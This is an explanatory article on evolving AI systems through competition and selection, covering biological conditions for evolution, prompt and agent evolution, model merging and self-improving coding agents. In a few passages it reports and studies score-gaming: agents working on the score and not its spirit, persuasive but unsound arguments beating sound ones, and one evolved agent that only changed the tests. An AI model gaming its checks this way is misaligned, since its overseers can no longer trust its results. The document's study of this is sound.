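# Evolving AI systems through competition: does the best reasoning survive?

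## What does it mean to let AI systems compete so that good reasoning survives?

Several proposals for developing AI borrow from biological evolution. A developer makes many AI systems, or many arguments written by AI systems, compete with one another. In each round, the developer makes altered copies of the better candidates and discards the worse ones. On this view, after enough rounds, good reasoning should evolve without anyone designing it, much as good eyesight did in hawks.

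The idea is a family of proposals with no single founding text. Some are working computer programs and others are thought experiments, and they have precursors in philosophy, economics and biology. The proposals differ on what competes and who picks the winners, but they share a logical structure that biologists have stated exactly.

### The conditions for evolution

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject. In plain words:

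1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differing reproduction).
3. Offspring resemble their parents in how well they do (heredity).

While all of these hold, the population will change. For example, when people in an office copy out a cake recipe, one cuts the flour and another adds almonds. Each new version mostly resembles the one it came from. After a birthday, colleagues ask for some versions and forget the others. Some years later, the office has a different cake that nobody planned.

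Lewontin noted that the principles require little. Inheritance can occur through genes or through culture, as it does with the recipe. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, selection still occurs. "Competition" in this sense means only that some candidates leave more copies than others, even if they never meet.

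In a 1985 passage reproduced in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the conditions necessary and sufficient. They are sufficient for change, but they involve improvement only relative to whatever is doing the selecting. Lewontin's 1970 paper gives an example from experiments in which the biologist Spiegelman and his colleagues let strands of RNA replicate in a test tube. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows replication. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage.

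Selection can also be fast. If one type leaves *m* times as many descendants per generation as its rival, Lewontin's formula for the rival's frequency after *t* generations is *p*ₜ = *p*₀*m*⁻ᵗ. In evening primroses, one kind of pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another. If nothing opposes that advantage, the losing gene becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. A population under such strong selection soon runs out of differences to select among, unless something keeps supplying new ones.

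These biological terms have slightly different meanings in AI. The *population* is the set of competing candidates. *Variation* means making new candidates by changing old ones, and *recombination* means making a new candidate from parts of two or more old ones. *Selection* is the rule for which candidates stay and multiply, and *fitness* is the score that rule uses. In biology, fitness is roughly the number of offspring an organism leaves, whereas in most AI systems of this kind the score comes first and a program uses it to assign offspring.

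### What can play the part of the organism

Lewontin argued that any entities with variation, reproduction and heredity may evolve, from molecules up to ecosystems. AI offers a similar range.

The smallest unit that could compete is a single argument, a page of text supporting some claim, which another system can rewrite or combine with a second argument. The philosopher Karl Popper laid out an earlier basis for this idea in essays that treat scientific knowledge, once it is put into language, as a separate entity that grows through critical selection (Popper, 1972). An argument can outlive its author and continue to succeed or fail after the author is gone.

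One step up is the prompt, the written instructions that steer a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it). A prompt is one part of an *agent*, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a trained model inside a "scaffold" of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A developer can vary any of these pieces or the whole scaffold, or can instead change the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine what it produces. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable, with gains that spread across many tasks.

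The largest unit that could compete is a product on the market. A chatbot leaves descendants when customers adopt it, its maker builds the next version from it, and rival firms imitate it. These descendants inherit its traits only loosely, but Lewontin's third principle requires just a correlation between parent and offspring.

Evolution requires copies that vary and pass on their variations. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that copying a model's weight file gives an exact duplicate, so a model that spread this way would replicate without evolving. Hintze therefore built very small language models that can make errors when they reproduce. Each outputs a string of text, a "genome", that is both the program that trains a new model and the data the new model trains on. The first genome was 1,791 bytes long. In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14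 were exact copies, and the rest didn't work, because almost any error in a piece of code breaks it. After Hintze padded the genome with comments, which the computer copies but never runs, a variation was inherited. The word "ever" became "evs." in one mutant, and all 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

The choice of unit matters because selection at one level can work against selection at another. Lewontin describes a mould in which defective mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, crowd out the healthy ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. In a second mould, selection among particles inside the cell favours a mutant, while selection among whole organisms works against it. Similarly, a developer who selects among arguments cannot assume that the agents writing them will become better reasoners, because the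 winning arguments may be defective ones that crowd out better ones.

### Bred populations and ecosystems

The proposals differ most in who or what does the selecting. In a *bred population*, the developer sets the selection rule. In an *ecosystem*, the developer provides the environment, and users, money or other agents determine which systems do well.

Alan Turing gave an early description of the version in which systems are bred. In the closing section of his paper on machine intelligence, he suggested building a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it (Turing, 1950). Nobody would get the child program right the first time, so the experimenter should try one, see how well it learns, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and natural selection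 becomes "judgment of the experimenter". He expected it to go faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a random mutation.

The experimenter in Turing's scheme is a *judge*, the term used here for the person or model that decides which candidate wins. Judges are easy to overlook. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that generated, modified and tested its own rules of thumb, and it looked like a machine improving itself. Ren and colleagues recount in their survey that a later critic, Jürgen Schmidhuber (also one of the survey's authors), emphasised how heavily EURISKO's success depended on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. On that reading, the user was a judge whom the description of EURISKO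 as self-improving left out.

*AI Systems Have No Hunger* works through the ecosystem version in full. It is an informal thought experiment, posted in March 2026 on the discussion forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a self-described outsider who is not an engineer. Each agent holds a balance of "I-Coins". It spends coins to answer users and earns them only when other agents read its output and pay for it from their own reserves. Judging others also costs coins, but it makes the judging agent more visible and so more likely to earn. An agent whose balance reaches zero faces permanent deletion, after which the survivors may absorb useful patterns from its data.

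The scheme does not fully meet Lewontin's conditions, because the opening post explains in detail how agents die but gives a rich agent no way to copy itself. The only inheritance is through what losing agents leave behind. The selection is also partly artificial, since the platform promotes agents whose balance stays between 90 and 110 per cent and demotes hoarders. Most real ecosystems of AI systems will likewise combine natural selection with a company's ranking rule.

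### Older versions of the idea

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a classic defence of the idea that truth gains from a contest between opinions. Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that even a false one helps people see the truth more clearly by challenging it. But he thought it more common than either case for rival doctrines to each hold part of the truth. His example was Rousseau, whose attack on civilisation was on the whole further from the truth than the views it attacked, but contained truths they lacked. It forced the elements of educated opinion to recombine in a better form, which is nearly recombination in the sense defined above.

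Mill's argument for letting opinions compete is the best known, and it depends on the quality of the judge. He called it "idle sentimentality" to believe that truth has an inherent power to prevail against persecution, and said its real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it. He also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian. He thought the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who hears both sides. But he considered such bystanders rare, writing that on any question that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging.

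Popper made the link to Darwin explicit, and *Popper's Darwinian Analogy* (Nanay, 2011) traces it through his career. In a 1937 talk, Popper described human thought as trial and error, the method living organisms use to adapt. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he wrote that scientists choose the theory that "by natural selection, proves itself the fittest to survive". For Popper, that theory must have withstood the severest tests so far and must also be the one that scientists can test most rigorously, whether or not it wins over an audience.

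Critics objected to both halves of the analogy, variation and selection. Popper at first thought new conjectures were random, like mutations. Imre Lakatos and others in his circle disagreed, arguing that a research programme develops in response to the objections it has met. By 1965 Popper agreed that trials are not completely random, since an organism learns from its mistakes. Lakatos also objected that theories, unlike organisms, do not die from a single blow. Nanay answers that selection requires only a difference in the number of offspring, not death. The first objection does little to weaken the analogy for AI. Turing had already counted informed changes as an advantage of the method, and a language model makes such changes when it reads a criticism before revising an argument.

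The psychologist Donald Campbell, who corresponded with Popper, generalised the scheme. He described creative thought as blind variation followed by selective retention. Popper adopted Campbell's name for the whole approach, "evolutionary epistemology".

Two computer scientists then turned the idea into running programs. John Holland, whose 1975 book introduced genetic algorithms (programs that breed solutions to a problem by mutation and recombination), later developed *classifier systems*, in which the population consists of simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Rules that fit the situation bid for the right to act, and a winner pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it. When the program succeeds at its task, the rules active at that moment receive the reward. Over many runs, the reward passes back along the chain of payments, so a rule that set up a good move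 also earns something. A genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the rich ones. In the 1990s Eric Baum built a stricter economy called "Hayek", after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Small programs bought the right to act from the previous holder, bankrupt programs were removed, and wealthy ones produced mutated offspring. Baum required that money be conserved and ownership be clear, so that a program could not grow rich through trades that didn't help the system as a whole.

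In Holland's and Baum's programs, new money entered when the system achieved something in its task. In the forum's I-Coin economy, by contrast, coins come from other agents or from users who may donate to an agent in difficulty, and nothing connects either payment to whether an answer was correct.

### Reasons for trying it, and the difficulty

People keep returning to the idea of letting AI systems compete because nobody can fully specify good reasoning. Turing estimated that, at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty people might finish the job by hand in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. Selection doesn't require a full specification, because a judge can often recognise a good argument without being able to say in general what makes arguments good.

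Rivalry itself may help, because a system that wins by beating another gains from finding its opponent's mistakes. The judge then sees errors that a lone author would have left in. *Debate*, in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, uses this incentive, as do markets in which reasoners bet on their claims.

A population also explores many lines of thought at once. Turing illustrated the advantage of this with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who starts at 51 and counts upward tries thirty wrong numbers before reaching 81. In a harder problem, the run of wrong answers at the start may be enormous, so it helps to have other searchers start elsewhere.

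None of this settles what the score measures, and selection improves whatever raises it. One commenter in the forum thread objected that agents whose survival depends on a number will work on the number, "not the spirit of the score". The proposal's author agreed, but replied that nature is full of mimics and parasites too. He wrote that what matters is whether cheating can be made harder than doing the job well. That describes the problem fairly but does not solve it.

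The difficulty of the problem depends on whether there is *ground truth*, a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the competitors and the judge. Arithmetic problems have it, and so do programming tasks where the program must pass a set of tests. In these cases the developer can tie fitness to correctness, and the remaining worry is a *scoring loophole*, a way to raise the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. For most questions of policy, ethics or forecasting, no such answer is available when selection has to happen. Fitness is then the judge's verdict, so selection rewards *persuasiveness*, the power to win that verdict whether or not the claim is true. Sound reasoning is one source of persuasiveness, and confidence, length and flattery may be others.

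Even a small bias in the judge matters, because selection compounds it. Suppose a judge approves 60% of sound arguments and 66% of slick but unsound ones, and each approved argument leaves one copy for the next round. The six-point difference would be hard to notice in any single verdict, but the ratio of slick to sound arguments grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the slick arguments outnumber the sound ones by about eleven to one after 25 rounds. If the approval rates were swapped, the sound arguments would win by the same margin. The outcome depends on *judge accuracy*, the share of cases in which the verdict agrees with ground truth, and more precisely on which kind of argument the judge's errors favor.

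## How does a population of AI reasoners vary, recombine and reproduce?

A small bias in the judge can grow because the same few steps run over and over. One pass through them is a *generation*:

1. The developer starts with a population of candidates.
2. A test or a judge gives each candidate a fitness score.
3. The selection rule picks parents, mostly from the high scorers.
4. A program makes offspring by changing one parent or combining several.
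5. The offspring take the places of the losers, and the loop returns to step 2.

### One generation of six prompts

Suppose a developer wants a prompt that helps a language model solve school mathematics problems. She tries six prompts, each on ten arithmetic questions and ten geometry questions. The scores in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Main instruction | Arithmetic | Geometry | Total |
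|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Work step by step | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| B | Work step by step and check the result | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| C | Work in numbered steps | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| D | Describe the figure before calculating | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| E | Answer at once | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| F | Answer in one word | 2 | 1 | 3 |

She keeps the top half (A, B and C) and drops the rest. A language model then writes three new prompts. It reads B along with the questions B got wrong, most of them geometry, and adds an instruction to list the known lengths first. The new prompt, G, scores 16. It then merges A and C into H, which scores 13, no better than A, because the two parents were almost the same prompt. Finally, it shortens A into J, which scores 9 because the model now skips steps. The population's average has risen from 10 to 12.8, and its best score from 14 to 16.

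The loop also discarded D, which came fourth overall but was the best prompt for geometry. A merger of B's arithmetic and D's geometry would have scored 17, but it is no longer possible without D.

Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, ran a loop of this kind on shorthand languages that a language model invents to reason in fewer words. They split their training questions into batches. The model invents a set of shorthands from the first batch and uses them to answer the second. The program selects the short, correct answers, and the model uses these and the shorthands that produced them to write the next set. The best shorthands pass into the next generation unchanged, a practice known as *elitism*, so a bad rewrite cannot erase them. Each generation also faces new questions, which makes it harder for a shorthand to survive by suiting only one batch.

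With the evolved shorthands, the model generated between a sixth and a third as much text as it did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, at similar accuracy. This count excludes the text needed to explain the shorthand to the model. The fitness score rewarded both correctness and brevity, and the gains were mostly in brevity.

### How a language model makes variations

Older genetic algorithms made variations by changing a digit or swapping two instructions at random, and most of the offspring were worse. This is tolerable when a candidate is a short list of numbers and testing it takes little compute. Random mutation works badly on code, as Hintze's broken genomes showed, and on large sets of weights. For this reason, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) left it out of their experiments with language models in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*.

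A language model can instead read the parent, look at where it failed and propose a repair, much as Turing's experimenter would. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, EvoOR-Agent, built for operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and logistics. Each agent in its population analyses a problem stated in words, turns it into equations, and writes code to solve them. To mutate an agent, a language model looks for weaknesses such as a missing constraint or an unsuitable solver, and rewrites either one phase of the work or all of it. In half of the mutations, the model can consult a library of techniques that another program has gathered from research papers and code. It works without the library in the rest, which helps keep the population varied.

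The drawback of informed changes is that they all reflect one model's tendencies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work in which a language model wrote code with less variety than the code in its training data. Adjusting the model's randomness settings did not fix this. A population whose variations all come from one model may therefore explore less than its size suggests.

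### Merging text, program parts and weights

The simplest way to recombine two texts is to show both to a language model and ask for a better one. *MultiGA* (Ng, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2025) does this with answers from several models. A separate model scores the answers. The top three become parents, each is paired with a mate drawn at random from the rest of the population, and the scoring model writes each pair's child.

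In one example, two models wrote database queries to look up information about a client. The queries scored 0.54 and 0.36, and the child query made by merging them scored 1.0. The first parent linked the client directly to a district, and the second brought in the table of accounts. The child reached the district through the client's account. It also returned a column that neither parent had used, so the merger also introduced new variation. Language models often make such changes when merging, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the parents.

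EvoOR-Agent recombines parts of programs. It writes out each agent's work as a chain of steps and pools the chains of the whole population into one map, joining steps that a language model judges to be equivalent. A new agent is a route through this map that no current agent follows. Every route must go through analysis, modelling and coding in that order, so the parts at least fit together. The program prefers some steps to others, according to the score

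Φ = γ · (fitness of the agents that used the step) + (1 − γ) · (rarity of the step)

with both quantities scaled to run from 0 to 1 and γ set to 0.5. Successful steps and neglected steps thus both have a chance, and steps that stay weak for several rounds drop off the map.

Huang and colleagues ran ten agents for eight generations. In each generation, the best two survived unchanged, five new agents came from mutation and three from recombination. Fitness was a weighted accuracy on 120 training problems. Scores in the first population ranged from 44.1% to 74.3%. The best score then rose to 77.5% in generation 2, 80.7% in generation 3, 84.8% in generation 5 and 87.3% in generation 8, and recombination produced each of those four agents. But mutation and recombination also produced agents that scored 46.8%, 49.9% and 64.9% in generations 2, 3 and 5, 20 to 31 points below the best of the same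 generation. Because the best two agents always survive, a practice called elitism, a bad child wastes only the computing time spent on making and testing it.

Evolution seems to work better with the map than without it. When Huang and colleagues evolved the agents as plain text, accuracy on the main benchmarks reached 75.8%, against 62.9% for the bare language model. Adding the map raised it to 84.1%, and adding the library as well raised it to 87.0%. Running the loop for longer didn't help. Between generations 8 and 15, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.7% on the training problems but slipped from 86.8% to 86.3% on a *held-out test* of problems that played no part in selection. The drop is small, but it is consistent with the population beginning to fit its training problems too closely.

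Weights are the hardest to recombine, because nobody can read them and choose the good parts. The usual method requires parents that descend from the same base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of parent *k* leaves a *task vector* τₖ, which contains everything the parent's special training changed. The child is the base model plus a scaled average of these changes:

θ(child) = θ(base) + *c* · (τ₁ + … + τ_K) / *K*

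If training has raised a certain weight in a mathematics model and lowered it in a coding model, averaging the two models cancels both changes. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 mergers in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, and seven of the merged models performed far worse than the base model. In one case, a mathematics model and a coding model solved 84.4% and 81.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the model merged from them solved 22.0%.

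Lee and colleagues measured the parents' disagreement as the variance of the task vectors at each weight. Using a score based on this measure, they flagged five of the seven failures and none of the fifteen harmless mergers, then correctly predicted 12 of 14 new cases in advance. Their repair shrinks the averaged changes and removes the small ones, and does both more strongly where the parents disagree. It brought the child back to 81.4%. Across six tests the repaired child averaged 67.8, better than either parent, but on a harder set of mathematics problems it solved 30.2%, while its parents solved 53.6% and 41.4%.

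Plain addition of task vectors looks much better in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), which covers four model families and sixteen benchmarks. It was the only method that reliably beat the base model and every parent, while more elaborate methods often made the model worse. The two results are compatible, since most of the mergers that Lee and colleagues tried were also harmless. The outcome seems to depend on how far the parents have diverged. Abrantes and colleagues compare such models to separate species, because a model that diverges too far from the others can no longer produce viable offspring with them.

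### Who gets to be a parent

Keeping the top half is a simple selection rule, but it is harsh on unusual candidates and gave prompt D no chance of becoming a parent. In a *tournament*, the program draws a few candidates at random and makes the best one a parent. If it draws two of the six prompts, B wins a third of the time, and D wins 2 times in 15 because it must be drawn with E or F. Larger tournaments favor the best candidates more strongly, and a tournament of all six would always pick B.

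An *archive* keeps nearly every candidate, so a candidate with a poor score can still become a parent much later. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program, uses a growing archive of this kind.

Other rules protect variety directly. *Quality-diversity search* keeps the best candidate of each kind. In MAP-Elites, a popular version, the developer draws up a grid of kinds, and a new candidate competes only with the candidate already in its cell. In the example, if the kinds are step-by-step prompts, figure-describing prompts and quick-answer prompts, then B, D and E survive. This saves D, but also E, which is good at nothing. The method depends on the developer choosing kinds that matter.

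M2N2, the system that Abrantes and colleagues built, avoids that choice by making models compete for training examples. Each example carries a fixed reward, and the models that solve it share the reward. If *sᵢⱼ* is 1 when model *i* solves example *j* and 0 otherwise, and *zⱼ* is the number of models that solve it, then

fitness of model *i* = Σⱼ *sᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*

Suppose D is the only prompt that solves five of the geometry questions. It gets five full points for them, while A, B and C split the points for most of what they solve, so D may rank above B despite its lower total. Nobody has to decide in advance that geometry is a separate kind of problem. Biologists call a set of resources like this, with little competition for it, a *niche*.

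M2N2 also chooses which models to pair. It picks the first parent by fitness, then favours a second parent that solves examples the first one fails, especially those that few others solve. It then splits both parents' weights at the same random point and mixes them, using more of one parent's weights before the split and more of the other's after it.

Abrantes and colleagues tested this on two small language models, one specialised in mathematics and the other in web shopping. The evolved models' scores below are averages over three runs.

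| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without choice of partners | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |

Sakana AI's summary for general readers, *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, says the merged model "excelled" at both tasks. It did excel at shopping, but in mathematics it lost almost half of its parent's score. A simple switch that sent mathematics questions to one parent and shopping tasks to the other would average 81.6, but would require storing two models. The choice of partners added 0.45 points, within the variation between runs, although it clearly helped in a smaller experiment with networks that read handwritten digits. The advantage of about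 three points over the ordinary genetic algorithm is better supported.

A raw score can mislead when agents take turns improving the same piece of work, because an agent that starts from good work will look better than one that starts from poor work. In each round, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, therefore give two coding agents identical copies of a project and the same earlier solutions, and the agent with the better new solution wins. The result changes their *Elo ratings*, which are scores computed from wins and losses in pairwise contests. The language model stays fixed, while each agent's written guidance evolves. An agent may revise its guidance as it works. The revised version joins the population with its parent's rating, and no agent ever leaves.

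The agents worked on a model that learns from a few worked examples how a physical system changes over time. It had trained on five examples at a time and broke down when given more, so the agents had to redesign the part at fault. Their guidance shows them learning from failure. In one run, they recommended an approach in their round 4 notes. By round 8 they had recorded that simple versions of it had fallen behind and that one family of extensions was unstable, and later agents changed the code accordingly.

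Yu and Yang then froze the top-rated agent from the end of each run and started it on the task from the beginning. One of the two frozen agents did worse than both runs with the unevolved agent. They attribute this to its guidance, which suited the late stage of the work, when the solutions were already good. If they are right, the agent was fitter only in certain conditions, like Spiegelman's mutant RNA. The experiment covered one task, with two runs of each kind, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

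### Why diversity matters and how competition destroys it

A population loses some of its variety even without competition. If six candidates are equally good, and each of six offspring gets a parent at random, each candidate has a (5/6)⁶ chance, about 33%, of leaving no offspring. On average, about two of the six lines vanish in the first generation. Selection speeds up this loss, and recombination makes the survivors more alike.

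In an experiment with handwritten digits, Abrantes and colleagues found that a genetic algorithm with recombination did better than one without it for roughly the first 12,000 steps. It then settled on a worse solution because its networks had become too similar for mergers to produce anything new. The share of training images that at least one network could classify correctly fell early in its run but stayed high in M2N2. When the researchers used the genetic algorithm to merge language models, nearly the entire population became copies of one solution.

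A larger population delays the loss, but with diminishing returns. In EvoOR-Agent, raising the number of agents from 6 to 10 improved held-out accuracy from 81.2% to 86.8%. Going from 10 to 20 added only 0.6 points and doubled the cost.

Diversity also matters when several models judge or answer together. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, which is the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). If they make identical errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

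Language models differ in the errors they make, but less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for any scheme that breeds from the most accurate models.

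Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A mistake in the answer key, for example, makes correct answers look like shared errors. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes counting shared wrong answers as a fraction of the cases where at least one model is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a test with a stricter baseline, which allows for each model's tendency to pick certain options. GPT-4.1 and several Claude models still shared some wrong answers, and they gave them consistently when asked repeatedly. But the test had only 46 questions, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

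Language models also resemble one another on creative tasks, where no answer is wrong. A 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' responses to such tasks are much more alike than different people's.

Shared errors affect selection as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, grading others against its answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Selection with such a judge would preserve the mistakes it shares with the candidates.

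One remedy is to start with candidates from several different models, but Ng and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this with MultiGA. On database queries, a mixed starting population reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for one seeded only by GPT-5. On a meeting-planning task, the GPT-5 population did better, with 95% against 88%, probably because the weaker models mainly added bad candidates. These figures overstate the method's performance because, where a true answer was available, the scoring step compared candidates with it and gave a match full marks. The accuracies therefore partly reflect how often some candidate in the population was right.

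A population of models can contain the correct answer far more often than a majority vote selects it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models, and at least one answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

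## How well does selection work when answers can be checked?

Selection works best when answers can be checked, because the fitness score comes from a program, a proof or an answer key, and a candidate gains nothing by sounding convincing. An answer key would have made the majority vote on Colombian law unnecessary, since anyone could have checked each model's answer and kept one that passed.

In mathematics and programming, checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. In the Zarankiewicz problem, for example, the goal is to place as many counters as possible on a grid without any four sitting at the corners of an upright rectangle. The maximum on a three-by-three grid is six, which takes some trying to find. On larger grids the maximum may be unknown, but a computer can still check any proposed arrangement. The problem suits evolution well because a valid arrangement with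 one more counter is clearly better.

### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) searched for mathematical constructions of this kind. A language model rewrote a short Python function, a program scored whatever the function constructed, and the better functions went back to the model to be rewritten again. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) describes FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), as extending the method from a single function to arbitrary blocks of code. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), AlphaEvolve can also pursue several goals at once, and its database of programs borrows from the idea of *islands*, separate populations that exchange candidates only occasionally. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the language models are not trained on the target problem.

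That paper applies OpenEvolve, a free imitation of AlphaEvolve, to the Zarankiewicz problem. Other successors aim to use fewer attempts. ShinkaEvolve rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and shifts its requests among several language models based on how well each has performed. *The Little Scientist* reports that it found record solutions to several tasks with as few as 150 candidate programs. *ResearchEVO* (2026) describes a system that explicitly decides whether to refine a function or restructure the whole program. It claims that the system needs a far smaller budget than AlphaEvolve, but this is a competitor's assessment and deserves some caution.

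### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent is a program, so a good one can write new versions of itself. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical "Gödel machine" that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

They started from one simple agent, which consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each iteration, a program draws parents from an archive of earlier agents. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of being drawn is proportional to

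*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children gets a selection weight of 0.5. Once it has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1. A childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks gets 0.047, about half as much, so weak agents keep a small chance of being selected.

Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The prompt for o1 included the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so the proposal could in principle have included answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the code changes and found no sign of this.

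Testing every child fully would have cost too much, so the program tested them in stages. The first ten tasks checked whether a child could still edit code. About half could, and the program discarded the rest. The children that passed attempted 50 more tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. A child that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two then attempted another 140.

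Over 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The measured rise was larger on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, from 14.0% to 38.0%, partly because selection favours agents that got lucky on those tasks.

Most changes were to tools and working methods. The original editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, and a descendant replaced it with one that swaps a single exact piece of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best. Two of the final SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents but still led to better agents.

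Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50-task set.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

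Without the archive, the system barely improved, because one bad change handicapped every later version. But some of the full system's advantage may come from extra spending. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each.

These results date from 2025 and used a language model from 2024, and the main benchmark is now known to be flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). These flaws affect the comparison between versions less than the absolute scores, since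 every version used the same model and tests.

### Using the whole population as evidence

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent agent improves by studying its own failures, without drawing on other agents in the archive that may have solved the same task. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, measured this kind of loss in a related method, Group-Evolving Agents, where a few parents share their records. In one run, the population as a whole solved nine more of the 60 training tasks than its best agent did.

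The proposed remedy, Population-Centered Evolution, adds a step before each change. A language model compares how all the agents so far handled one task and writes a short summary of what separates success from failure. Of the 17 agents recorded on one task, six had solved it, ten had submitted nothing, and one had changed only the tests. Giving agents more retries had not reliably fixed these failures. The comparison pointed to the part of the program that ends an attempt, which never checked whether the agent had produced a repair. The child agent got this check and a limited number of further tries.

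Yan and colleagues ran both methods for ten generations of two children each, with the same DeepSeek models and the same starting agent.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Tokens used | Polyglot | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 52.0% | | 65.1% | |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 68.9% | 2.98 billion | 90.8% | 0.99 billion |
| Population-Centered Evolution | 72.1% | 1.92 billion | 96.7% | 0.41 billion |

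The new method used fewer tokens (words or parts of words, the units in which providers measure a language model's work) because its agents finished their tasks in fewer steps. Its lead of 3.2 points on SWE-bench is about six tasks out of 200, which would be weak evidence alone. But Yan and colleagues repeated the evolution twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot, and on both benchmarks their weakest run found a better agent than the rival method's strongest run. The new method also scored higher on every set of tasks held out from evolution.

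With a 2026 model and no evolution, a simple starting agent solved 52.0%, slightly more than the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine reached after 80 iterations. Evolution then added another 20 points, so it still helped with a better model.

### Evolving the weights

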